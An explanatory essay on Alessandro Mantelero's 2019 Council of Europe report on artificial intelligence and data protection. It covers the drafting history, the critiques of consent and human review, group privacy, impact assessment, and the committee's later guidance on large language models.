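# Alessandro Mantelero's Council of Europe report on artificial intelligence and data protection

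## The report, its author and the 2019 guidelines

*Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection: Challenges and Possible Remedies* is a report on how data protection law should deal with artificial intelligence. The Italian law professor Alessandro Mantelero wrote it for the Council of Europe in 2018 and completed it in January 2019. On 25 January 2019, the committee that oversees the Council's data protection treaty adopted a short set of guidelines that builds on the report. The Council of Europe's booklet *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019) contains both texts. Mantelero argues that individual consent protects people poorly against systems that run on large amounts of data, and that developers and users of such systems should assess the effects on rights, groups and society beforehand.

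### The Council of Europe and its treaty

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Its 1981 data protection treaty is usually called Convention 108. States outside Europe can join. Cabo Verde and Mexico did so on 1 October 2018, bringing the total to 53 parties, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2018) on the committee's November meeting.

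In data protection law, the data subject is the person the data are about. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how the data are processed, such as a bank that scores loan applicants. A public body in each country, the supervisory authority, enforces the rules. The EU's own law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires controllers to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a study of the risks, before any high-risk processing.

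A protocol modernising the 1981 treaty opened for signature on 10 October 2018, while the committee was working on AI. Lawyers call the modernised treaty Convention 108+. Moldova's supervisory authority, the National Center for Personal Data Protection, summarises the additions in *Protocol amending Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2026): more categories of sensitive data (including genetic and biometric data), safeguards for decisions based solely on automated processing, and clearer obligations for controllers.

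Convention 108+ is not yet in force. It needs at least 38 ratifications and, on the latest count, has 34. The Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026) records the most recent, on 15 May 2026. This matters for the guidelines because the committee tied them to the new text, referring to Article 9 on the rights of data subjects and Article 10 on product design. In the meantime, the 1981 treaty continues to bind its parties.

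The Council of Europe usually shortens the committee's official name to the Committee of Convention 108, or T-PD. Its members are the parties to the treaty, which mostly send officials from ministries and supervisory authorities. The committee writes guidance on how the treaty applies to new problems and gives opinions on states that want to join. A smaller Bureau prepares its plenary meetings.

### Mantelero's earlier work for the committee

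When he wrote the report, Mantelero was associate professor of private law in the department of management and production engineering at the Polytechnic University of Turin. In the same year he published HRESIA, a model for assessing the human rights, ethical and social impact of data use. He had already prepared the first draft and all later versions of the committee's guidelines on Big Data, the analysis of very large datasets for patterns, which the committee adopted on 23 January 2017.

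That adoption was not unanimous. In a written procedure among 50 voting members, Germany and Ireland objected, and Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg abstained, according to a footnote on the cover page of the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the Protection of Individuals* (2017). The footnote gives no reasons. The order of the headings, which CR International's *Guidelines on Protecting Individuals' Personal Data in a World of Big Data* reproduces, at least shows what Mantelero and the committee emphasized. Ethical and socially aware use of data comes first, risk assessment second, and consent fifth of nine.

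Mantelero treated the AI report as a continuation of this work. He thought that much of the 2017 guidance applied directly to AI, including risk assessment, testing, expert committees and the freedom of human decision-makers to disregard a machine's recommendation. He also thought AI required new remedies, such as a broader impact assessment and possible limits on its use.

### From the June draft to the January text

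The first version, Mantelero's *Report on Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 11 June 2018. He offered it as an outline for discussion at the committee's June plenary, and said that it expressed his "personal viewpoint" and that he would develop it in light of members' comments.

The order of topics in the first half of the report stayed the same through to January, but some edits softened the tone somewhat. In June Mantelero wanted fundamental rights to prevail "over the logic of efficiency and profit"; in the corresponding sentence of the final version he reaffirms their predominance but leaves out profit. In both versions he concedes that assessing products in advance may raise costs and delay their launch, but in January he added that the approach will cut costs and increase efficiency in the medium to long term. Another edit made the text firmer. In June he wrote that legislators "can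 limit" AI applications to safeguard individual and societal interests, and in January that they "should aim to curb" them.

The Bureau discussed a revised report with Mantelero in Paris in late September and circulated proposed "guiding policies" for comment, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2018) on that meeting. Draft guidelines, separate from the report, followed on 17 October. The plenary of 20–22 November examined them with Mantelero but did not adopt them. It asked for a revised draft, to be followed by a Bureau meeting in December, a last round of comments and approval by written procedure. The revised draft came out on 30 November.

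### What the delegations changed

The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains the written comments that six delegations sent before the November plenary. Comparing them with the successive drafts gives a fair idea of which delegations got the changes they asked for. Several of the new formulations follow a request closely, but that a particular comment caused a change can only be inferred, because delegations also discussed the text in person.

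The most consequential change weakened the role of individuals and communities in decisions about AI. Under the first version of the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from October, they "should have the right to freely decide" what role AI plays in influencing social dynamics and in decisions that affect whole groups. Switzerland asked whether the committee meant to assert a right or to have civil society take part in the debate on AI. The revised draft of 30 November omitted this right. In the committee's final wording, individuals and groups should be "informed and actively involved in the debate", and the sentence has moved from the general principles to the advice for policy makers.

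Italy, by contrast, wanted a new principle that AI systems "must allow users to have constant control" over purposes and effects, both individual and collective. The committee took up the idea but weakened it. The November draft kept "must" but dropped "constant". In the adopted text, AI applications "should allow meaningful control by data subjects", and the committee did not define "meaningful".

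The October draft called on supervisory authorities as well as controllers to adopt "algorithm vigilance", meaning continued monitoring of a system in use for unexpected harm, as is done with medicines. The Latvian authority asked whether this implied new obligations outside its existing functions. In the final text, the duty falls on developers, manufacturers and service providers. Supervisory authorities support and monitor their vigilance programmes, and governments should give the authorities sufficient resources to do so.

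Germany, one of the two objectors of 2017, sent back an edited version of the whole draft. It asked that any duties of transparency and prior assessment in public procurement respect business secrets, and it obtained a proviso for "confidentiality safeguarded by law". The duties still became firmer, because the October draft said that procurement procedures "could" impose them and the January text said that they "should". The October draft also told developers to adopt participatory risk assessment. Germany wanted them to consider it, and the committee settled on encouraging it. Germany left blank the point that would have given supervisory authorities the power to scrutinise a company's expert committee when its independence or ability was in doubt. The final text omits that power and asks only for "appropriate mechanisms" to ensure independence.

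Switzerland also secured two additions that protect the individual data subject. People should be told when they are interacting with an AI application, and they should have a right to object to processing based on technologies that influence their opinions and personal development. But the drafting mostly weakened protections for groups, whose interests were central to Mantelero's argument.

The committee did not adopt some requests. Estonia, for example, proposed that controllers seek an authority's advice only where a data protection impact assessment had revealed a significant impact that they could not reasonably mitigate. The committee kept the broader rule, under which the potential for a significant impact is enough.

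### The two texts and their standing

The final report has two parts of about fourteen printed pages each. In the first, Mantelero describes the state of the art. He explains why data made the recent advances in AI possible and how those advances affect consent, bias and data minimisation (the principle of using no more data than necessary). The second part covers remedies, including limits to AI use, transparency, risk assessment, expert committees, participation, liability and vigilance.

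The proposals rest on three precepts: regulation should start from values, including social and ethical ones; it should rely on assessing and managing risk; and the people a system affects should participate. Mantelero admits that data protection law does not cover all of this. He argues for starting there because it reveals how and why organisations use data, which anyone must know before judging the effects on other rights. He also prefers broad principles to detailed legislation because, he says, detailed rules cannot keep up with technical change and leave less room for local context.

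The committee adopted only part of this framework. Mantelero lists participation among five key elements of AI development based on Convention 108, alongside proportionality, responsibility, risk management and transparency. The committee's equivalent list has nine elements but omits participation, which appears later among the things the committee encourages.

Mantelero set aside questions specific to one sector, such as employment, the courts or crime control, along with environmental and political effects, because he wanted to focus on data processing, which all AI applications have in common. He did not choose between liability regimes. He also left out human-like AI and its possible risks for humanity, because he judged existing technology to be "still very far from so-called General AI". That judgement looks badly dated in late 2026, when single general-purpose models write software,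 prove research-level theorems and carry out long tasks as agents.

The two texts differ in authority. A disclaimer on the report says that the opinions in it are Mantelero's responsibility and do not necessarily reflect the official policy of the Council of Europe. The guidelines are the committee's own text. They are not binding, but the committee presents them as "baseline measures" that governments and companies should follow. Within days, the Council of Europe's *New Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019), a notice of 30 January, blurred the distinction by attributing several of Mantelero's sentences to the committee and referring to "the adoption of a legal framework".

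The guidelines contain 27 points on five pages. Six give general guidance, twelve are for developers, manufacturers and service providers, and nine are for legislators and policy makers.

### Later guidance from the committee

The committee returned to AI in January 2021 with guidelines on facial recognition. Its current project concerns large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting models behind chatbots, and follows much the same process as in 2018, with a report by outside experts first and guidelines afterwards. The committee endorsed the report, Barberá and Popa-Fabre's *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), in June 2025. As with Mantelero's report, the opinions are the authors' own.

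In June 2026 the committee was still drafting the guidelines, along with another set on neuroscience, according to the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026). A further draft followed on 26 August. PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026) reported that the timetable pointed to adoption at the plenary of 17–19 November 2026, although the committee had not committed to a date.

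The August draft is explicitly an interpretation of Convention 108+ and adds no new rights or obligations. Its drafters distinguish the model from the system around it, which may include memory, search and connected tools. They place the privacy risk in the whole system, so they want controllers to test all of it before launch and again after any significant change.

A separate section covers agents, systems that choose their own steps and act through tools. Before an agent does anything with significant or irreversible effects, a human reviewer should have real authority to stop or reverse it. Some models generate intermediate "reasoning" text while working through a problem, and the drafters say that a controller who owes a person an explanation of a decision should not treat that text as a reliable audit record.

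## Why consent, disclosure and human review are not enough

Consent is one of several legal grounds on which a controller may process personal data. Under both the GDPR and Convention 108+, it has to be free, specific and informed. Consent is free if people can refuse without suffering for it, specific if it covers a stated purpose, and informed if they understand what the controller will do with the data. Mantelero thinks AI makes each of these conditions hard to meet.

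### The case against consent

Mantelero makes this argument in two short paragraphs of section I.5 of the Council of Europe booklet. Some of his reasons are that privacy notices are long and technical, many people do not know what happens to their data, and the algorithms are often complex and obscure. Better drafting could shorten the notices and education could raise awareness, but neither would help much where the developers themselves cannot explain how a model reaches its results.

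Other reasons concern whether people consent freely. Social lock-in keeps people on a service because their friends or colleagues use it, and technical lock-in keeps them there because their files or devices do not work elsewhere. Mantelero adds "hidden nudging", in which a company that has profiled its users can arrange their options so that they pick the one it prefers without noticing. People who are locked in or nudged may understand the notice perfectly and still not be choosing freely. Obscure interface design can impair both understanding and free choice, since a designer can hide the explanation or the button for refusing.

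According to a footnote on specificity, analysts who search large datasets for patterns often cannot name their purpose when they collect the data, because they do not yet know what they will find. Developers of machine learning systems have a purpose from the start, but may be unable to predict or explain how the system will achieve it.

A lack of knowledge and a lack of freedom need different remedies, because better information does not help a person who has no alternative. Mantelero does not rank his reasons or measure their importance. He relies on what privacy scholars have "repeatedly pointed out".

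### Experiments with consent banners

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, studied how 563 American Chrome users responded to cookie banners, which ask visitors to a website whether it may track them. The participants installed an extension that showed banners in six randomly assigned designs and, where it could, passed their choices on to the websites. They visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week.

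During ordinary browsing, people shown a neutral banner accepted all cookies in 61 per cent of cases, rejected them in 14 per cent and closed the window in 22 per cent. Hiding the "reject all" button behind a settings menu cut rejections by 9.4 percentage points, or about two thirds. On the assigned sites, where people rejected cookies more often to begin with, it cut rejections by 17.8 points, from 24 per cent. Changing the colour or order of the buttons had little effect.

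Just over half of participants (52.2 per cent) believed that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, whereas most American websites treat closing it as acceptance. After allowing for such beliefs, Farronato and colleagues estimate that about 30 per cent of users meant to reject cookies, but the average participant clicked "reject all" only 16 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence for two of Mantelero's premises, that interfaces are obscure and that people lack awareness. It is weaker evidence that consent is hopeless, because most people accepted cookies even when nobody steered them, and the researchers called their decisions "reasonably informed" based on their survey answers.

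*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), a repost of a 2021 article, reports two earlier experiments with more discouraging results. In the first, most of the 228 participants agreed to every request, whether or not the design nudged them to. In the second, with 255 participants, the nudges favoured privacy instead. Preselecting the private option, or making the other one harder to choose, did change people's choices, but they felt no more in control. If a default can change people's choices that easily, those choices are poor evidence of what they want.

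*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats a warning that many banner experiments have small samples and participants who click "accept" out of habit. It adds that people may share data more readily when they expect researchers to protect it. The Chrome study is less affected by these problems because it was larger and observed real browsing. But cookies are a fairly easy case, and none of these experiments tested lock-in or nudging based on a personal profile, so there is less evidence for the part of Mantelero's argument that concerns freedom.

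### Partial remedies and the zero option

Mantelero names four remedies that other scholars have proposed: transparency, risk assessment, broad consent and dynamic consent. He says none of them solves the problem, though alone or combined they may strengthen self-determination in some contexts.

Broad consent and dynamic consent come from medical research. A patient who gives broad consent lets a tissue bank use a sample for a range of future studies, within agreed rules. Because this consent is less specific, it can cover purposes that nobody could predict when it was given. Under dynamic consent, researchers keep in touch with the patient through an online system, ask again when a new use comes up, and let the patient change earlier answers. This restores specificity but requires many more requests. Even cookie requests take appreciable time. Participants in the Chrome study spent 7.34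 seconds on each neutral banner, and Farronato and colleagues estimate that if every site asked, the banners would take up about $4 of a user's time per week. Neither form of consent helps a person who is not in a position to refuse.

Mantelero's zero option is more radical because it extends self-determination from the use of data to the use of AI itself, including a right to a "non-smart" version of a device or service. He quotes Canada's privacy commissioner on the "erosion of choice" for people who would have preferred the ordinary appliance. The option also lets a community decide what role AI should play in its affairs. Avoiding AI can reduce the amount of data needed, since surveying a sample of the population takes far less than feeding everybody's records into a model.

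The zero option is straightforward for a kettle or a television, at least while someone still makes the plain model. It is harder where people would suffer for refusing AI, which is where they most need the option and where it is most expensive to provide. Suppose a town uses an AI system to assess applications for housing benefit, and lets applicants ask for a human assessor instead. If human assessment takes three months longer, a family behind on its rent has little choice. The town could hire enough assessors that applicants lose nothing by refusing, but it would then lose much of the saving for which it presumably bought the system.

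A similar problem arises at work. Mantelero mentions wearable devices that employers give employees to monitor their health, and that employees may also use for sport. An employee could decline the device, but the employer would know who had declined.

Mantelero is aware of the imbalance of power in both settings. For public services, he wants an evaluation of whether the proposed AI system is needed, and public auditing if the authority goes ahead. In effect, he relies here on the collective side of the zero option. That seems sensible, but it can conflict with the individual side, because a community that votes for the AI system may leave a dissenting resident with no alternative.

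### What disclosure can achieve

One response to poorly informed consent is to tell people more. Mantelero supports greater transparency, especially in the public sector, but he points out that the term can mean several different things.

The least demanding form of disclosure is a statement that an organisation uses AI. Mantelero thinks this does little against unfair use. A rejected loan applicant who learns only that "an algorithm was involved" has nothing to contest.

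An organisation could go as far as disclosing the structure of its algorithm, which might let outsiders find bias in it. But trade secrets often prevent this, and even without them the model may be too complex for people to understand. In predictive policing, disclosure might defeat the purpose of the system. Disclosure can also conflict with the controller's duty to keep other people's data secure.

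Mantelero prefers a middle course, which is to disclose the logic of the system. This might mean describing the input data and expected output, or explaining which variables count and how much. Some designers let people change the inputs and see how the result changes, although users may misjudge which input mattered. Any such explanation is difficult with deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of calculation. The difficulty persists with language models, and the committee's 2026 warning about "reasoning" text applies to them too.

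A reader who sees only the algorithm will miss any bias that comes from the training data. Developers themselves may not know what their datasets contain. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national supervisory authorities, adopted guidelines on web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. A developer who lets a crawler follow every link may find it hard to establish whose personal data it has collected, according to *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*.

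Every kind of disclosure has two further problems. Developers keep updating their models, so a description is accurate only for the version it describes. People also have to find the information, interpret it and judge its importance, and most lack the time and skill to do so. Mantelero also notes that a right to an explanation concerns a decision about one person and does not address effects on groups.

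Disclosure still has a modest use. Even an organisation that cannot explain its model can explain why it chose such a complex tool, and a journalist or city councillor can argue about those reasons without reading any code.

### The freedom to disagree with a machine

Data protection law gives people some protection against decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Mantelero argues that an organisation does not solve the problem by having an employee sign off on each result. This is probably the strongest part of his argument.

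He gives several reasons why the employee may just follow the recommendation. Mathematics looks objective, and the analysis behind the recommendation is hard to check. The employee is often junior and may fear sanctions for ignoring the system. Over time, officials who defer may lose the ability to decide for themselves, a point he takes from the American legal scholars Brauneis and Goodman. He concludes that the presence of a human decision-maker "is not per se sufficient". The test should be whether that person has effective freedom to decide otherwise.

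The psychological reasons for deferring to a risk score need different remedies from the organisational ones. Training might make a caseworker less impressed by the score. It will not help if she has to write a page of justification each time she departs from the score and nothing when she follows it, because only her employer can change that requirement.

Mantelero gives no figures on how often people defer, and Brauneis and Goodman say only that deference "may" weaken officials' capacity. If a system is right more often than its reviewer, deferring to it will usually produce the better decision, and this objection to human review has grown stronger since 2019. Mantelero answered partly that AI at the time had higher error rates in most complicated decisions, which is a weak argument now. He also argued that an organisation applies the same system to everyone, so a flaw in it affects many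 people in similar circumstances, whereas a human mistake affects one case. That argument has held up better. On this view, the reviewer is there to catch the flaw, and she needs enough time, information and standing to do so.

When nobody can oversee a system effectively, Mantelero thinks the question becomes whether to adopt it at all. He wants the affected groups to take part in that discussion.

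### AI training without consent

Training generative AI on scraped web pages is one of the largest uses of personal data, and developers in Europe now largely justify it under the GDPR by relying on legitimate interest rather than consent. This ground has three conditions: the company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests or rights of the people concerned must not override it.

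The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says the GDPR sets no hierarchy among legal grounds, so consent has no priority. The Board's 2026 guidelines on web scraping go further. According to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean for* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the Board thinks consent will probably be unavailable for scraped data because developers have no direct relationship with the people concerned and can rarely identify them. Publishing something online does not count as consent to scraping either. The Board also says that informing everyone may be "objectively impossible". The guidelines are not final, since the EDPB was taking comments until 30 October 2026.

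EU governments want to write the practice into law. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents them and is separate from the Council of Europe, agreed its position on a package of GDPR amendments, as its *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. A new Article 88bis would expressly allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). An April draft had opposed such an article, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. The article is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

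This development supports Mantelero's diagnosis, because regulators have more or less accepted that informed consent cannot work for scraped data. It also changes how people's ignorance affects a company's legal position. Under a consent rule, a click by someone who has not understood the notice still counts in the company's favour, at least until somebody challenges it. Under legitimate interest, supervisory authorities may consider what people could reasonably expect, including whether they know that their data are online at all, so their ignorance can count against the company.

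But people also lose their veto. They can still object, and Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* notes that developers should offer a way to opt out before collection. An objection made after training is worth less. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) notes the Board's admission that a model cannot easily unlearn what it has learned. People's protection therefore now depends heavily on how seriously companies weigh other people's interests against their own.

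### The defence of individual control

The best defence of consent starts from that last point. The Austrian privacy group noyb objects that Article 88bis would in effect assume that a company's interest prevails. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls the change "digital expropriation". The Council's text refers to the right to object and to controllers' existing duties, but noyb replies that these would apply anyway. This is a campaign group's reading of a text still under negotiation, but it identifies a real danger in the critique of consent. A company can agree that consent works badly, drop it, and put nothing demanding in its place.

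Defenders can add that many of the defects can be fixed. If hidden buttons cause most of the harm, legislators can ban them. They could also let people choose once, in the browser, and require websites to comply. In a May 2026 summary in *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin estimate that browser-level controls would benefit consumers 150 per cent more than banning manipulative designs. However, KIberblick reports that the Council's position contains no obligation for browsers.

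Individual rights can also help people against a powerful opponent. Turki reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that Uber drivers requested access to their data to defend their rights as workers. A risk assessment by Uber itself would be unlikely to help them in this way.

A defender of Mantelero can accept most of this. The drivers relied on a right of access, which does not depend on consent, and Mantelero never proposes to weaken such rights. He objects to the idea that a person's agreement is enough to make data use acceptable. A browser setting works for cookies because the practice is familiar and the question is always the same, but it would be much less useful for a model whose future applications nobody can list. One person's refusal also cannot stop a company from drawing inferences about her from other people's data, an effect that Farronato and colleagues deliberately leave out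 of their calculations. On balance, the reply succeeds as an argument against relying on consent as the main safeguard, but it gives no reason to remove consent where people can understand the question and are in a position to refuse.

### What the 2019 guidelines kept

The word "consent" does not appear in the 2019 guidelines, although the Big Data guidelines had a heading for it two years earlier. The committee lists lawfulness among its principles, so consent remains available as a legal ground. But the clauses on individuals rely instead on control, information, objection and human intervention.

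AI applications should allow "meaningful control" over both the processing and its effects on individuals and society. This is broader than anything a consent form offers, but also much vaguer. The committee followed Mantelero in preferring disclosure of a system's logic to disclosure of its code. People have a right to learn the reasoning behind the processing applied to them, and the consequences of that processing. The right to object to technologies that influence opinions and personal development is relevant to his concern about nudging, but people can object only to influence they notice.

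The committee's version of the zero option is weaker. It encourages developers to provide "feasible alternatives" to AI applications, citing users' trust, but does not mention a right to a non-smart version. The clause is also addressed to developers, manufacturers and service providers, so an employer who only buys a system could leave its alternative switched off without going against this advice.

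The guidelines take two approaches to human review. In one clause, the committee asks designers to protect people from significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing without regard to their views, which keeps the test that Mantelero found insufficient. In another, for legislators and policy makers, the committee takes up his criticism. It identifies overreliance on AI and the fear of challenging its suggestions as threats to human autonomy, and says that decision-makers should remain free not to follow a recommendation. The committee did not say how an employee can use that freedom when her manager expects her to follow the recommendation.

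## Assessing effects on groups and society before a system is used

Even a well-informed person with a free choice decides only about her own data. Such decisions leave out the interests that people share as members of a group affected by data use, as distinct from each person's own claims. Mantelero's second argument concerns these shared interests, which he calls the collective dimension of data protection.

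### Groups that nobody joined

Courts and legislators had sometimes considered the social effects of data use, but data protection rights always belonged to the individual data subject, who usually had to exercise them alone. Mantelero argued in *Personal data for decisional purposes in the age of analytics* (2016) that this was no longer enough once companies and governments could analyse the behaviour of whole communities. He wanted groups to be protected as well, from discriminatory and invasive processing.

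Mantelero describes two older legal notions of group privacy in his chapter of *Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot. One covers what members of a group, such as spouses or a lawyer and client, tell each other in confidence. The other covers an organisation's internal affairs. Both assume that members know they belong to the group.

Analysts may use software to group people by shopping habits, lifestyle or circle of friends. These groups need not match sex, religion, ethnic origin or any other category that discrimination law traditionally covers. The members do not know one another, often do not know they are in a group, and can move from one group to another. Mantelero (2017) adds in *Towards a big data regulation based on social and ethical values* that decision-makers then treat everyone in a group alike, including people who do not fit its description.

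The usual remedies work badly here. An individual can complain only about a disadvantage she has noticed. Employees can choose representatives to negotiate over surveillance at work because they share an employer and know their colleagues, but the members of a cluster don't know one another and so cannot choose representatives. Mantelero finds a closer model in consumer law, where associations and public authorities act for buyers who have never met. Somebody would still have to decide which association may speak for a cluster whose membership keeps changing. His solution is the impact assessment itself, since working out whom a system affects also helps identify whom to consult.

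The nature of the group's interest is less clear. Mantelero thinks it is more than the sum of the members' interests. His example is a lender that scores people by the small area they live in, whatever their own finances. Some residents may not object to this use of their data, but he thinks the residents have a common interest in not being stigmatised as likely defaulters. Because the members disagree, he bases this interest not on their preferences but on values he takes society to hold generally, such as equality and freedom. He compares the interest to environmental protection.

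A critic could reply that the argument then depends entirely on equality and that the group adds little. That seems partly right, and the collective dimension is perhaps most useful as a reason to look for harms that no individual would report. An impact assessment does not require the stronger claim in Mittelstadt (2017), *From individual to group privacy in big data analytics*, that groups assembled by algorithms have their own privacy interests, to be weighed alongside individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis.

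### The night-shift drivers

A footnote in Mantelero (2018), *AI and Big Data*, gives the clearest example. It cites a 2014 report on civil rights and big data, which describes how the American insurer Progressive offered its best rates to drivers who installed a small monitoring device in their cars, but counted late-night driving against them. People on low incomes are more likely to work night shifts, so they would bear more of the cost of the drunken and reckless driving that happens disproportionately at those hours.

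The footnote gives no figures, but an invented example shows how this works. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers who drive late at night. 900 are shift workers who each cost it $300 a year in claims, and 100 are party-goers who each cost it $1,200. If the insurer knows only the hour of driving and charges everyone the average of $390, it overcharges each shift worker by $90 and undercharges each party-goer by $810.

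Each of these drivers might reasonably agree to the device. A night nurse may still pay less with it than without it. A right to correct her data does not help her, because the data are accurate. If she asks for a copy, she will find a list of journeys she did make, but she would need everyone else's data too to see the pattern.

Whether the group has been wronged is debatable. All insurers sort people by imperfect signs, and if tired drivers crash more often, or drunk drivers hit sober ones, part of the surcharge reflects a real risk. But somebody has to decide how much people should pay for risks that come with their working hours, and individual drivers can't settle that by consenting. Correcting the problem also has a drawback, because the insurer would probably have to collect more personal data, such as occupation or destination, to tell the nurse from the party-goer.

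### Why Mantelero wants to act early

Bias, meaning a systematic error that disadvantages some people, can enter a system in several ways. Analysts may measure the wrong thing, clean the data badly or look for evidence of what they already believe. The data may also reflect past inequality. Amazon trained a recruitment tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and by 2015 realised that it was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally. Data can also leave people out. Boston's StreetBump app detected potholes through residents' smartphones, which older and poorer people were less likely to own. The city noticed and corrected for this, but Mantelero worries that less enlightened officials might not.

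After a system produces a discriminatory result, its owner may struggle to find the cause. In the Council of Europe booklet, Mantelero quotes the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who says that people may easily see that something is wrong with the data but struggle to say what. Even someone who has identified every source of bias may not know how much each contributed. Mantelero concludes that assessing a system beforehand and designing it responsibly can be more effective than analysing it afterwards.

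This does not quite follow. If experts cannot trace a bias when they have a system's results, they are unlikely to foresee it before running the system. Mantelero's proposal for testing is more convincing. He wants developers to run simulations on a limited amount of data before large-scale use, and he mentions a suggestion that they record where training data came from. Tests also reveal bias through results, but before the system has harmed many people. Testers still need to know which groups to compare, which may not be obvious when clusters match no familiar category. Mantelero concedes that this can make the assessment of bias controversial.

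### Human error and machine error

Mantelero gives four reasons why human bias and mistakes, which people often cite in defence of AI, do not excuse machine error. He accepts that accurate AI can reduce human bias.

Mantelero begins by arguing that a flawed system affects many people, while a human mistake affects only one. But human mistakes can also affect many people. A prejudiced loan officer can make the same mistake for years, and a bad staff manual affects every branch. Still, officials differ, so an applicant whom one of them misjudges may succeed with another. If every landlord in a town uses the same screening software, an applicant it wrongly rejects has nowhere else in town to rent. But a single correction to the software can help every later applicant. Using one system for many decisions is therefore a good reason to test it and fix it quickly, but it does not show that people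 should make the decisions instead.

Mantelero's claim that people make fewer errors than AI in complicated decisions is now his most outdated, although he made an exception for fields such as image labelling. His sources date from 2016 to 2018, and one of them is an attempt to predict judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. After the advances of 2025 and 2026, nobody can assume that people make fewer errors just because a task is complicated. But AI's success in mathematics or software does not show how well it judges people. A proof checker can confirm a theorem, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Each use therefore needs its own comparison between the system's error rate and that of the officials it would replace, and the system will sometimes make fewer errors.

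He also says that society accepts and excuses human error differently from machine error, which affects its willingness to adopt fallible AI. He offers no evidence for this. Even if he is right, a mistake is not worse because people resent it more, and attitudes may change as AI becomes familiar. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his own account of officials who trust a score because it looks objective. A better argument would be that officials can give reasons for their decisions and be disciplined for them, though legislators can also make a company answer for its software.

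The remaining reason, the distribution of harm, is the strongest. Mantelero objects to comparing only the number of victims, as a German government paper did when it said that automated driving must at least reduce harm compared with human driving. He also considers who the victims are, how severe the harm is and in what conditions it occurs. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 60 of 1,000 applicants, spread evenly, and software wrongly refuses 40, of whom 30 belong to a minority of 100. The overall error rate falls from 6 to 4 per cent, while the minority's rises from 6 to 30 per cent. Better average accuracy does not remove this problem. The same comparison can also favour the software when the officials' mistakes fall on one minority.

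Mantelero adds that a precautionary approach requires preventing risks, while a comparison of total harm requires only reducing it. But the existing human process may itself be harmful, in which case delaying a better one also hurts people. He does not say how to weigh that harm.

### Three layers of values

An assessor needs a standard to assess against. Setting one is fairly simple for data security, because accurate and secure data are desirable everywhere. But social and ethical values differ between communities, so Mantelero adopts a three-layer "architecture of values" from the Big Data guidelines.

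International charters, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, provide the common values. The assessor then considers the values and social interests of the community concerned. An ethics committee identifies more specific values for a particular use of data. In the insurance case, an assessor might start from the right to non-discrimination, then ask whether the community expects motorists to pay for their own risk or to share it. The committee might settle on a rule that nobody should pay more because of the hours their employer sets.

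One objection is that a community's values may be unjust. For example, a town that distrusts a minority may welcome software that closely monitors that minority. Mantelero acknowledges that these values are relative, so he anchors the assessment in human rights. The Big Data guidelines likewise list the protection of human rights among the norms that data use should not prejudice. This rules out the plainest abuses, but Mantelero also says that social and ethical values influence the balance between competing rights, and local prejudice could enter there. He does not explain who speaks for a divided community, or which community counts when a company sells one product in many countries.

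### Committees, participation and supervision

Mantelero considers expert committees at two levels. A national committee would issue general guidance, as national bioethics committees do, but its work could overlap with that of the data protection, competition and security authorities. A company committee would advise on specific applications. It creates less overlap and can question developers while they are still designing the system. When social issues are significant, he wants this committee to include legal, ethical or sociological expertise, along with knowledge of the field. One expert might be enough for simpler applications.

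A company that appoints and pays its own advisory committee can choose agreeable members. Mantelero raises the problem of independence, and suggests that legislators might empower supervisory authorities to scrutinise committees whose failings affect data processing. He otherwise accepts both internal and external committees, provided that there are no conflicts of interest, and refers to best practice for preventing them. He does not say who should appoint the members or whether they may publish their advice. This matters most in fields such as predictive policing, where outsiders are least able to tell whether a committee is doing its job. Mantelero expects committees to be particularly important in these fields because transparency and public involvement are difficult.

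Experts may also miss what affected people know. A hospital porter, for example, could probably have told the insurer about night shifts. Mantelero wants affected groups to take part because they can point out risks that the controller has ignored and help design the system. People cannot take part if they do not know they belong to an affected group, so a union or charity would often have to represent them.

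A company can also use participation as an excuse by saying, after harm occurs, that it consulted everyone and nobody objected. Mantelero replies that decision-makers remain responsible for the whole process and must not use consultation to evade that responsibility. The principle is sound, but he proposes nothing to enforce it, such as a duty to publish objections and explain why the company rejected them.

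Controllers should also consult the supervisory authority when a use may significantly affect people's rights, and ask how to reduce the risks. This safeguard is weak because the controller first judges how serious the risks are. Mantelero saw the same problem in the GDPR. He feared that many controllers would underestimate risks and avoid consulting, partly because the authorities lacked resources. His report repeats the duty to consult but does not solve this problem.

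Another objection is that the procedure is paternalistic, because a company may drop a service on ethical grounds even though some customers would have used it. Mantelero answers that a slightly paternalistic approach compensates for people's lack of knowledge and real choice. He adds that, in his model, companies assess themselves and remain free to decide how to act on the results. This freedom makes the procedure less paternalistic, but it also means a company may ignore the findings where the harm is most profitable.

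### Algorithm vigilance

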